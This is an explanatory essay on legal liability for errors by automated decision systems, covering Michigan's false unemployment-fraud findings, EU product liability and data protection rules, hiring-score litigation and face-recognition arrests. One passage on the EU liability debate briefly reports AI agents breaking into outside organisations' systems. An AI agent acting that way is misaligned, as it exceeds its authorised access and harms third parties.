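Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that the system had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. An initial state review found a 93 percent error rate. Bridge Michigan attributed that figure to the agency's own review, which found that nearly 21,000 workers had been falsely accused, but Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) says the state's auditor general conducted the review.

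These sources probably describe the same review. The dissenting judge in 2023 said it covered 22,427 cases, and 93 percent of that is 20,857. She added that the 93 percent figure had since been questioned.

The error rate for all the cases is less certain. According to the state's evidence, MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings, and the plaintiffs argued that at least half of them, or about 33,900, were wrong. Carr says roughly 40,000 people were wrongly accused. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) describes a similar number as the agency's early estimate of people affected by the automated findings, some of whom may have committed fraud. One person could also have several findings, as Kristen Mendyk did.

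A proper review would have been worth the money even if it missed most of the false findings. If reviewing each finding took an hour and cost $60, reviewing all 67,740 would have cost about $4.1 million. If half of the findings were false and the review caught all of those, it would have cost $120 for each false accusation prevented. If it caught only a quarter of them, it would have cost $480. Both figures are far below $6,962, the smallest bill among the last four plaintiffs.

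### Why the claims against the contractors went on

Cahoo and the others sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages when someone acting with state authority violates their constitutional rights. They argued that the defendants had deprived them of property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond.

In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let this claim proceed against agency officials but rejected claims about equal protection and unreasonable seizure. It also refused the officials qualified immunity, which shields them from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized tax refunds without first giving people a proper hearing, which was clearly unlawful under earlier cases.

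FAST and CSG argued that the agency had caused the harm because it made all the decisions. Lawson rejected this argument in March 2021. He reasoned that a company can be liable for what somebody else does with its work if the result was foreseeable. He relied on a New York case in which a probation department recommended that a man attend Alcoholics Anonymous, which had religious content, and a judge ordered him to go. The department was liable because a judge would naturally follow its advice. Similarly, Michigan had hired CSG as an expert, so CSG could expect the agency to do what it recommended.

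Lawson found FAST's argument stronger, because the evidence suggested it might have had very little control over the agency's policies. But a jury could still find that FAST helped cause the harm by building a system that gave people little chance to respond. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. That defence covers a private company's reliance on the law as it then stood, but not on its customer's orders. Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

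His reasoning about foreseeability fits Calabresi's approach, since a party that can't foresee a harm can't weigh the cost of preventing it. But foreseeability is a much easier standard to meet than Calabresi's. FAST could foresee false accusations even if the agency could have prevented them far more cheaply.

### When a vendor counts as a state actor

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company is liable under Section 1983 only if a court treats it as a state actor. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) describes three ways a company can qualify: it performs a function that traditionally only the state performs, the state directs or compels its actions, or the two act jointly.

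In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's January 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*, Judge Lawson looked for a close connection between the state and the conduct that had harmed the claimants. Selling software to a government isn't enough to show one, even for a company with no other customers. But employees of the two contractors worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. CSG's employees also led teams that included state employees. Lawson concluded that the state and the contractors were "entwined", so the claims could proceed.

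This test does not identify who can prevent errors most cheaply. A vendor that sells one standard product to 40 agencies from its own offices is less entwined with any of them than FAST was with Michigan, but a single correction by that vendor would help far more people. Vendors could also reduce their risk of liability by keeping their engineers away from the agency, where the engineers might notice false accusations.

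Crawford and Schultz would look instead at what the product contributes to a decision. They think a company that supplies the core logic of a decision should be held responsible for it, unlike one that sells an agency a word processor. One of their examples is Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state started using an algorithm. Arkansas residents successfully sued the state but did not sue the vendor. Crawford and Schultz think a ruling against an agency that had little to do with a system's design does little to protect people from the next such system, especially when vendors sell their software in several states.

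This approach suits a vendor whose own model makes the judgment, as in the example with 40 agencies. It would be less helpful against FAST, because Michigan supplied the logic. CSG, which proposed the income spreading, might be easier to hold liable, though it sold advice rather than software.

### How the Michigan cases ended

In December 2020 Judge Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, because whether each person had received fair notice depended on individual facts, such as whether they had seen the letters. He later dismissed one of the five plaintiffs because he had answered an older, clearer questionnaire. The contractors then faced four claims instead of tens of thousands. Even if each claim had been worth $50,000, the total of $200,000 would have given a vendor little reason to spend $2 million on a correction.

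In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Moffett-Massey and Geskey, the only officials left in the case. The evidence now showed that none of the four plaintiffs had lost benefits while still receiving them. The agency had taken money from them months or years later, after sending notices and offering appeals, and no earlier case clearly prohibited that. The majority agreed that income spreading made no sense and a computer should not judge whether someone had meant to deceive. But it said it would have reached the same result if staff had done everything by hand.

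The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide. She thought the harm occurred when the agency found someone guilty, so an appeal offered afterwards came too late. She also cited state auditors' finding that more than 90 percent of calls to the number printed on the notices went unanswered. With so few calls answered, an appeal was not an easy way for people to protect themselves.

The ruling did not cover the contractors, and no court ever decided whether they were liable. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, January 2024) reported that the plaintiffs had dropped the case. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial.

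Most of the compensation came from a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which claimants brought against the state in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The legislature then appropriated the $20 million for the settlement, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. One of the claimants' lawyers told Bridge Michigan that every class member would receive more than they had lost.

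The class had only about 3,000 members, partly because the state's supreme court had limited who could claim. Other people got refunds after the agency reviewed its findings under an earlier settlement, but refunds did not pay for a lost house or car.

The agency was best able to prevent the errors, but the settlement probably did little to make it more careful. The money came from a special appropriation seven years after the suit began. According to the dissenting judge, the agency's operating fund had grown by $152 million during the short time it used MiDAS.

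### Whether courts can find the cheapest avoider

Critics doubt that courts can apply the test. Edmundson thinks a court will rarely have the data to work out an efficient level of safety. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that technology changes too quickly, and social costs are too hard to measure, for a court to identify reliably which party could have avoided the harm more cheaply. Rizzo would hold a defendant liable for the harm it caused, even if it had behaved reasonably.

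In the example with one agency, review beats recalibration only if it prevents more than 60 percent of the harm. If tired caseworkers approve most flags and prevent only 30 percent, review only breaks even, and the vendor becomes the cheapest avoider. At that same rate with 40 agencies, the vendor alone should act. A court would therefore have to know how well caseworkers review flags, and even simpler facts can take years to establish. In *Cahoo*, the parties still disagreed after four years of litigation about who had written a one-page questionnaire.

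Rizzo's solution is less useful when several parties have caused the harm. CSG, FAST and the agency all contributed to the false accusations in Michigan, so a rule based on causation alone doesn't determine how they should share the loss. The 1972 test is more helpful here because a court needs less information to apply it. The court may not know how many errors caseworkers would catch, but it can tell that the agency could find out by checking a sample of their decisions, and could then retrain them or ask for better software.

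Deciding who is liable afresh in each lawsuit can also weaken the incentive to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* considers an accident that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows the other's costs or can therefore predict which of them a court will blame. Care by one party reduces the risk of liability for both, so each relies too much on the other to prevent the accident. A vendor and an agency could easily end up in this position. A legislature could avoid this by announcing in advance that the agency pays the claimant and specifying when the agency can recover the money from the vendor.

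A general rule will sometimes charge the wrong party, but that mistake is easier to correct between two organisations with a contract than when it leaves claimants with the loss. Lawmakers should still check whether the rule works. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book a classic but criticises Calabresi for condemning the negligence system without studying how it operated. Calabresi also claimed that replacing negligence with workers' compensation had greatly reduced workplace accidents, but Posner cites later research that leaves this unclear, and some suggesting that injuries may have increased because workers took less care. Claims that liability would make benefits agencies more accurate need the same kind of evidence.

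### Cheap prevention and fairness

Another objection is that the cheapest avoider may not deserve to pay. Suppose the agency's claimants could appeal for $40 each instead of $400. All 20,000 appeals would then cost $800,000 and prevent $6 million of harm. The net saving of $5.2 million would slightly exceed the $5 million from review, making the claimants the cheapest avoiders. If the law left the loss with them for that reason, they would pay for the appeals and bear the $4 million of harm that appeals could not prevent, although they had done nothing wrong.

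Calabresi treated justice as a limit on what the law may do to reduce costs, but Posner complains that he never made the limit clear and rarely applied it. For false accusations, a reasonable limit would be that an honest claimant should not bear the loss just because she could have appealed cheaply. The search for the cheapest avoider would then cover only the organisations that chose to build, sell or use the system.

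This limit need not make prevention more expensive, because the person who takes a precaution doesn't have to be the one who pays for the harm. An agency that owes compensation for false flags could give each claimant $40 to appeal, spending $800,000 in total to save $6 million. It would also have a reason to make appeals cheaper, which is largely within its control because it writes the letters, sets the deadlines and employs the people who answer the phones. If claimants bear the loss instead, a complicated appeals process costs the agency nothing and may save it money, because fewer people will win their money back.

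It may also be unfair to make a vendor pay for errors that no reasonable company would have found. Under the arrangement suggested for the 40 agencies, the vendor would pay only for harm that a worthwhile correction would have prevented, and the agencies would bear the rest as a cost of using the software.

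## Which losses count and whether victims can prove their case

Even when the law makes a benefits agency pay for its false accusations, a claimant gets nothing if courts don't compensate her kind of loss or if she can't prove that the system caused it. Both problems are common with decision-making software, because its errors mostly make people lose money and opportunities, and the evidence is usually on somebody else's computers.

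### Why negligence law leaves out lost money

If a careless van driver hits a cyclist and breaks her arm, he owes her for the injury and for the wages she loses while it heals. If he instead knocks down a power line and a café has to close for the day, the café usually can't recover its lost takings from him. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant's body or property. In its 2020 Restatement on economic harm, the American Law Institute recognised no general duty to avoid causing such losses by accident.

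One reason courts limit compensation for purely financial losses is the number of possible claims. Physical damage tends to stop near the accident, but financial damage can spread from a café to its baker and the baker's suppliers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit, and warned of liability to an "indeterminate class". In 2019 California's highest court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

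This is a good reason to limit claims, but not to refuse them all. When an agency wrongly stops a woman's benefits, her landlord may lose rent and her grocer may lose a customer. A court could compensate the woman but not the landlord or the grocer, because the agency made a decision about her by name. Robodebt produced unlawful debts for about 433,000 people, a very large class but a determinate one, since the government had all of them in its records.

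The other reason is that buyers and sellers can decide by contract who bears these losses. A business that buys software can pay extra for a warranty or accept a cap on liability in return for a lower price. If a business that accepted the cap could then sue in negligence for its lost profits, it would get protection it had chosen not to buy. The same reasoning can apply to consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will have to cover any money the agent loses. Customers can avoid that risk by not sharing those details.

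A benefit claimant has no contract with the vendor. Nobody offered her a lower price for accepting the risk, and she can't charge anyone more to cover it. If the rule changes, the vendor can raise the price for its next customer, though it could object that it set its current price on the assumption that it would owe claimants nothing.

In benefit cases, a better argument for the bar is that legislatures have already provided appeals and refunds, so judges should hesitate to add damages. That argument works if the refund comes quickly, but a late refund does not pay for a car the claimant lost while waiting.

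### Five harms and four kinds of law

The bar on pure economic loss applies to negligence, and other kinds of law have their own limits. The table gives the usual position for five typical harms. The first column of answers covers American law, the next two cover both American and EU law, and the last covers EU law.

| Harm | Negligence | Product liability | Anti-discrimination law | Data protection law |
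|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped benefits | Rarely, because the loss is purely financial | No | Only if the decision was discriminatory | Yes, if a breach of the law caused the loss |
| Lost chance of a job | Rarely | No | Yes, if the rejection was discriminatory | Possibly, but causation is hard to prove |
| Detention | Rarely, because other claims fit better | Only for a resulting injury | Only if it was discriminatory | Possibly, under a separate EU law on police data |
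| Distress | Rarely without physical injury or danger | In the EU, only for a recognised illness | Often, but not in every kind of case | Yes, even if it is minor |
| Unequal treatment itself | No | No | Yes | Only if it also breached data protection law |

Anti-discrimination law is the main route for job applicants, but it leaves some losses uncompensated. Under Title VII, the main American statute on workplace discrimination, applicants can recover damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional. An applicant who proves disparate impact, the theory that survived in the Workday case, can get lost pay or a court order but nothing for distress. Title VII also doesn't help applicants whom an inaccurate system rejects for reasons unrelated to a protected group.

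### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed its product liability rules partly because of AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that come onto the market from December 9, 2026. A fraud detector in use before that date stays under the old rules unless an update or its own learning later changes it substantially.

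Under the directive, any person harmed by a defective product can claim, whether or not she bought or used it, but companies cannot. Software counts as a product even if customers only reach it through the cloud, which settles the issue on which June Rodgers's claim failed in New Jersey.

The manufacturer is liable without fault, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component, such as a face-matching model inside a vendor's product, also counts as one. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the claimant can sue the company that warehouses and ships the product. A distributor is liable if it can't name any of these parties within a month. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can reduce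 what they owe the claimant.

A deployer that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the software and then puts it into service becomes a manufacturer. An agency that builds a system for its own use may also be a manufacturer, but only if running the system counts as a commercial activity, which is doubtful for checking welfare claims.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such software into a product it sells, the vendor, not the original developer, is liable for the defects.

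The list of losses is much less generous. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the claimant doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data she doesn't use for work. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves.

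Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags a mother, and the agency makes her repay €3,000. She becomes clinically depressed, spends €2,000 on therapy and loses €4,000 in wages. If she wins her case, the developer owes her the €6,000 she lost because of the illness, and perhaps something for her suffering if national law allows it. It does not owe her the €3,000, so she would get nothing if she had stayed well.

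Even the first woman would have trouble winning. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and an accusation can be inaccurate without being unsafe in the usual sense. The developer could also point out that the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. She could reply that the harm came from running the software, not from reading a file. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

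### How the directive helps claimants prove a defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways, starting with access to the developer's records. Once she has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the material in a form she can understand. According to the recitals, the developer may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has.

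If a developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

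In complicated cases, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure, and if the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The European Parliament and Council cite machine learning as one source of difficulty, and say that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

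The directive also does not reduce the developer's liability when a third party, such as a careless caseworker, contributes to the harm. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product.

These rules would have helped in several of the American cases. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge held that privilege may shield some bias-testing data the company prepared at its lawyers' direction, but Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the applicants can still seek the underlying data on how the tools performed. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that many EU countries do not extend privilege to communications with a company's in-house lawyers. But the directive's rules on proof apply only to claims brought under it,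 so they would not help an applicant whose only loss was the job.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands, whose parliaments were already considering theirs. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline.

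A directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has adopted it, so people suing a vendor in a country that adopts it late may have to rely on the older law in the meantime. Some national versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complicated cases easier to use, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

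### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 addressed negligence cases in which a claimant can show that someone was careless but not that the carelessness changed what the software did.

Suppose an agency ignores the developer's instructions about which wage records to use, and the system then flags an honest claimant. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that the agency broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the flag, and that the flag caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the flag, unless the agency proved otherwise. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems.

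This presumption would not have helped someone harmed by a careful agency. It also would not have let victims recover more kinds of loss, because the proposal left that to national law. French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, while Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property, which do not include money alone. The same presumption might therefore have helped someone with a purely financial loss sue a vendor in France but made no difference in Germany.

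The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On October 22, 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president argued in the European Parliament over whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

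Kokalari overlooks compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give the people harmed a right to damages. Van Sparrentak compares AI to a charger, but the Product Liability Directive already covers a product that burns down a house. The larger gap is for people who lose money or work, and a new act that treated AI like a charger would not help them.

The debate was mainly about other victims. It followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, sometimes during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists lawmakers who see gaps in the law after these incidents. One of them, Axel Voss, belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, so the disagreement is not simply between parties. But benefit claimants and job applicants may get little from a new proposal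 if it is written for hacked businesses.

### Compensation under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives Europeans a right to compensation for lost money. Anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the organisation responsible. The organisation is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for what caused the damage. Stopped benefits and distress can both count, and so can missing out on a job if the applicant can prove that the breach was the reason.

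In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people favoured. One man was offended by his result and asked for €1,000. The court held that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that countries can't refuse compensation because the damage is minor.

Minor harm usually leads to small payments. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for Facebook users whose only loss was control of data that strangers had copied from the site. Someone who can document a lost benefit should be able to claim much more.

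A wrong decision doesn't always breach the GDPR, so two rulings on automated scoring are important. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it disclosed only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, and the people they affect have a right to information about the logic involved.

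The court worried about the same gap as Judge Lin did in the Workday case. If the bank alone had made a decision, it could not have explained the score, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so. The test also resembles Chang's proposal to hold vendors liable when recruiters nearly always follow a ranking, and it has the same weakness, because the person affected does not know how much the bank or recruiter relied on the score or ranking.

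In February 2025 the court decided a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how a change in her data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

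These rulings make errors easier to find. They are less help to people dealing with public agencies, because the GDPR lets governments authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards. Even with an explanation, a person still has to prove that a breach caused her loss.

### People who do not know that software scored them

A right to an explanation is of little use to people who don't know that an automated system may have been involved. Someone who applies for a job online typically sees a form and then a rejection. The reason could be a recruiter's judgement, a requirement the employer set, or a score from a company she has never heard of. She can't ask that company for her data if she doesn't know its name.

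A falsely accused benefit claimant is better off in this respect, because the agency has to tell her it wants money back. She can dispute the figures even if she never learns software produced them.

Some American states are beginning to require notice. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. The state's draft rules would have made them name the product and its developer, but Epstein Becker Green reports that regulators withdrew the draft in June. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to give the tool's trade name and the kinds of data it uses if the tool interacts directly with applicants. That requirement might not cover a system that ranks applications in the background.

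European discrimination law partly addresses the problem. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in Germany, was turned down twice for the same kind of post without an interview and wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count a refusal to provide any information as evidence against the company. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that won't reveal whether it used a scoring tool.

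### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two rejected applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to get similar information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and Starbucks. The applicants' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from the internet and other sources and rates their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard low-scoring applications before anyone reads them.

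The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than debts. A "consumer report" can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that others expect to use in deciding whether to employ them. A company counts as a consumer reporting agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes plaintiffs' attempt to fit Eightfold's "Match Score" into these definitions.

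If the score is a consumer report, Eightfold has to follow reasonable procedures to make it accurate and let applicants see and dispute it. Before rejecting someone because of a report, an employer has to give them a copy. Applicants would learn about their scores in time to correct them, and they would not have to prove that the software was biased. Kistler told The New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," according to the National Law Review.

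Eightfold replies that the act doesn't apply to software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants give them, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Polenberg, a lawyer who represents businesses, agrees in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He argues that AI software responds only when a customer activates it, so the developer neither chooses whom to assess nor furnishes a report.

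That argument is too broad, because it would also cover a credit bureau, which supplies a report only when a lender asks for one. Polenberg is more convincing when he asks who gathered the information and who controlled it. An employer that uses a program to sort its own applicants' CVs is doing its own evaluation. A company that adds information from elsewhere and returns an assessment is much more like a bureau. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) similarly distinguishes organising facts, such as job titles and dates, from generating judgements about qualities such as "hireability".

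The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view in its 2024 guidance, which suggested that a company could be covered if it used data from public sources or other employers to generate its scores. The guidance would have helped the applicants, but FindLaw reports that the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. Eightfold says it relies on data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". That answer leaves open whether the company uses one customer's data to score another's applicants.

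The applicants sued in a California state court on January 20, 2026. The case was in federal court by April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), and Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it on April 20. In September, Epstein Becker Green still described the case as a test of whether the theory works.

Under the act, each person can claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving financial loss. A million scored applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. But in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a violation is not reckless, and therefore not wilful, if the company's reading of the statute was wrong but objectively reasonable. Because nobody had settled the question before, Eightfold could lose the argument over the act's meaning and still owe no fixed damages. Applicants would then have to prove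 actual losses.

Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, often because they shared a name with someone on it. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, plus punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the false flags. Scored applicants should be in a better position than the other 6,332, because employers received their scores. State courts may be more open, but California's appeal courts disagree about whether people suing there under the act need a concrete injury, according to *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026).

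### What statistics can show about one applicant

People who can see their own scores may spot a mistake, such as a missing degree, but finding a bias requires comparing many people's scores. Even a clear bias across a group may not prove that any particular member lost anything.

Suppose 10,000 older and 10,000 younger applicants are equally qualified. A scoring tool leads to interviews for 1,000 of the younger applicants but only 600 of the older ones. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large between such large groups. If the only relevant difference is how the tool treats age, about 400 older applicants missed an interview because of their age.

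A fair tool would also have rejected 9,000 of the 9,400 older applicants who didn't get an interview, and nobody can tell which 400 it would have interviewed. For any one of the 9,400, the chance that bias made the difference is 400 in 9,400, or about 4 percent. If each has to prove that bias more likely than not made the difference, all 9,400 lose, although the tool certainly harmed hundreds of them.

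The result changes when success is common. Suppose an employer uses the tool for promotions, and 7,000 of the younger workers but only 3,000 of the older ones are promoted. Bias then explains 4,000 of the older workers' 7,000 rejections, or 57 percent, so every rejected older worker could win full damages. Under the ordinary standard of proof, victims of bias get nothing in competitive hiring, where most applicants fail anyway, and courts overcompensate when most people succeed.

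### Comparing the remedies

Suppose an interview leads to a job one time in five, and the job is worth $30,000 more to the applicant than what she would otherwise have earned. A missed interview then costs her $6,000 on average, and the 400 missed interviews cost $2.4 million in total. If all 9,400 older applicants without an interview make a claim, different rules would produce these payments:

| Rule | Payment to each applicant | Total |
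|---|---|---|
| Applicant has to prove she lost an interview | $0 | $0 |
| Employer has to prove she did not | $6,000 | $56.4 million |
| Fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 | $100 to $1,000 | $0.9 million to $9.4 million |
| Damages for the lost chance | About $255 | $2.4 million |

Reversing the burden of proof works well when the employer has evidence that settles the question, such as an applicant's lack of a required licence. Since *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), American courts have required an employer with a proven pattern of deliberate discrimination to show that it would have rejected a particular applicant anyway. When nobody can know whether it would have, the party with the burden loses nearly every time, and in this example the employer would pay more than 23 times the harm.

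Under German law, an employer that can show that a rejected applicant would not have got the job even without discrimination owes her at most three months' pay for non-financial harm. The EU Court of Justice accepted such a limit in 1997, provided that the employer has the burden of proof.

Fixed damages avoid the question of causation and are cheap to administer. They work best for harms that are real but hard to price, such as never getting the chance to correct a false profile. But the amount doesn't depend on the size of the loss. In the table, fixed damages of $255 would match the harm, while $1,000 would make the employer pay almost four times the harm.

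Damages for a lost chance come closest to the actual harm. The calculation for each applicant is:

(400 ÷ 9,400) × $6,000 ≈ $255

English courts accepted damages for a lost chance in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). A theatre manager had failed to give one of 50 finalists in a beauty contest a fair opportunity to compete for 12 acting jobs. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but she kept the £100 a jury had awarded her. Many American states allow similar claims when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. In *Doll v. Brown* (1996), Judge Posner suggested compensating workers in the same way when they lose a fair chance of promotion. American judges have sometimes calculated the total pay that a group lost through discrimination and divided it among the members.

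Under this method, most of the money goes to people who lost nothing, and the 400 who did lose an interview each receive about 4 percent of its value. The method is much better at making employers and vendors pay for a bias than at compensating the people the bias harmed. If courts can identify the strongest candidates, they can compensate victims better by giving those candidates a larger share.

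Nobody would sue alone for $255, so the remedy depends on collective actions and on how many people join them. If only a tenth of the 9,400 opt in, the employer pays about $240,000, and a $500,000 correction to the software no longer looks worthwhile, even though it would prevent $2.4 million of harm. An action that includes everyone unless they opt out avoids this problem. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a recent class action over a coding error that allegedly altered some of the scores a credit bureau reported during about three weeks in 2022. A federal judge gave the $100 million settlement initial approval in August 2026.

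Unlike the applicants, a benefit claimant doesn't need statistics or damages for a lost chance, because the agency can usually work out from payslips whether she owed the money. She needs access to the record that led to the accusation, and a rule that lets her recover the resulting financial loss. Shifting the burden of proof away from the victim is also fairer in her case than in the applicants', because the agency is the one claiming the debt and can check it.

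For job applicants, every remedy except fixed damages depends on data about thousands of other people. Only the employer and the vendor have that data, and they may be better off not keeping it. Lawmakers could require them to keep scores and outcomes for several years, and let courts presume bias if the records are missing. The Product Liability Directive has a similar presumption against products that lack required logs.

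## Whether lawsuits reach the police and change what they do

Liability prevents errors only if the organisation that pays for them changes how it works. Policing is a hard case because the law shields officers from many claims and taxpayers fund most of what victims recover. Several people arrested after false facial recognition matches have sued, and their cases show what obstructs such claims and what happened to police practice afterwards.

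By July 2026 there were 15 publicly known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States, according to *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the amended complaint in Robert Dillon's suit. The real number is probably higher. Police arrested an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Police can also leave the software out of their paperwork, and people who never learn that it picked them out can't challenge the match. When a Louisiana detective sought a warrant for Randal Reid, he cited "a credible source" and did not mention face recognition. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes reports in which officers wrote only that they had identified a suspect after reviewing footage and investigating further.

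### What counts as a reason to arrest

These suits mostly rely on Section 1983, the civil rights law that the Michigan claimants also used. The right at stake is the Fourth Amendment's protection against arrest without probable cause. Probable cause means enough evidence for a reasonable officer to think there is a fair chance that the person committed a crime, so an officer can have it and still arrest the wrong person. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), a Texas sheriff held a man for three days on a warrant meant for his brother, who had been using his name. The Supreme Court rejected the man's claim and wrote that the Constitution "does not guarantee that only the guilty will be arrested." Civil rights suits therefore do not hold police strictly liable for arresting the wrong person.

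A face match alone is weak evidence. The software scores each photograph in its database for similarity to the picture of the suspect and returns the closest ones. A score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person. If only one in a million photographs of other people scored that high, a search of Florida's 38.5 million images would still return about 38 wrong ones. Even if the culprit's photograph were among the results, any particular candidate would have about a one in 40 chance of being the culprit. If the culprit were not in the database, every candidate would be innocent.

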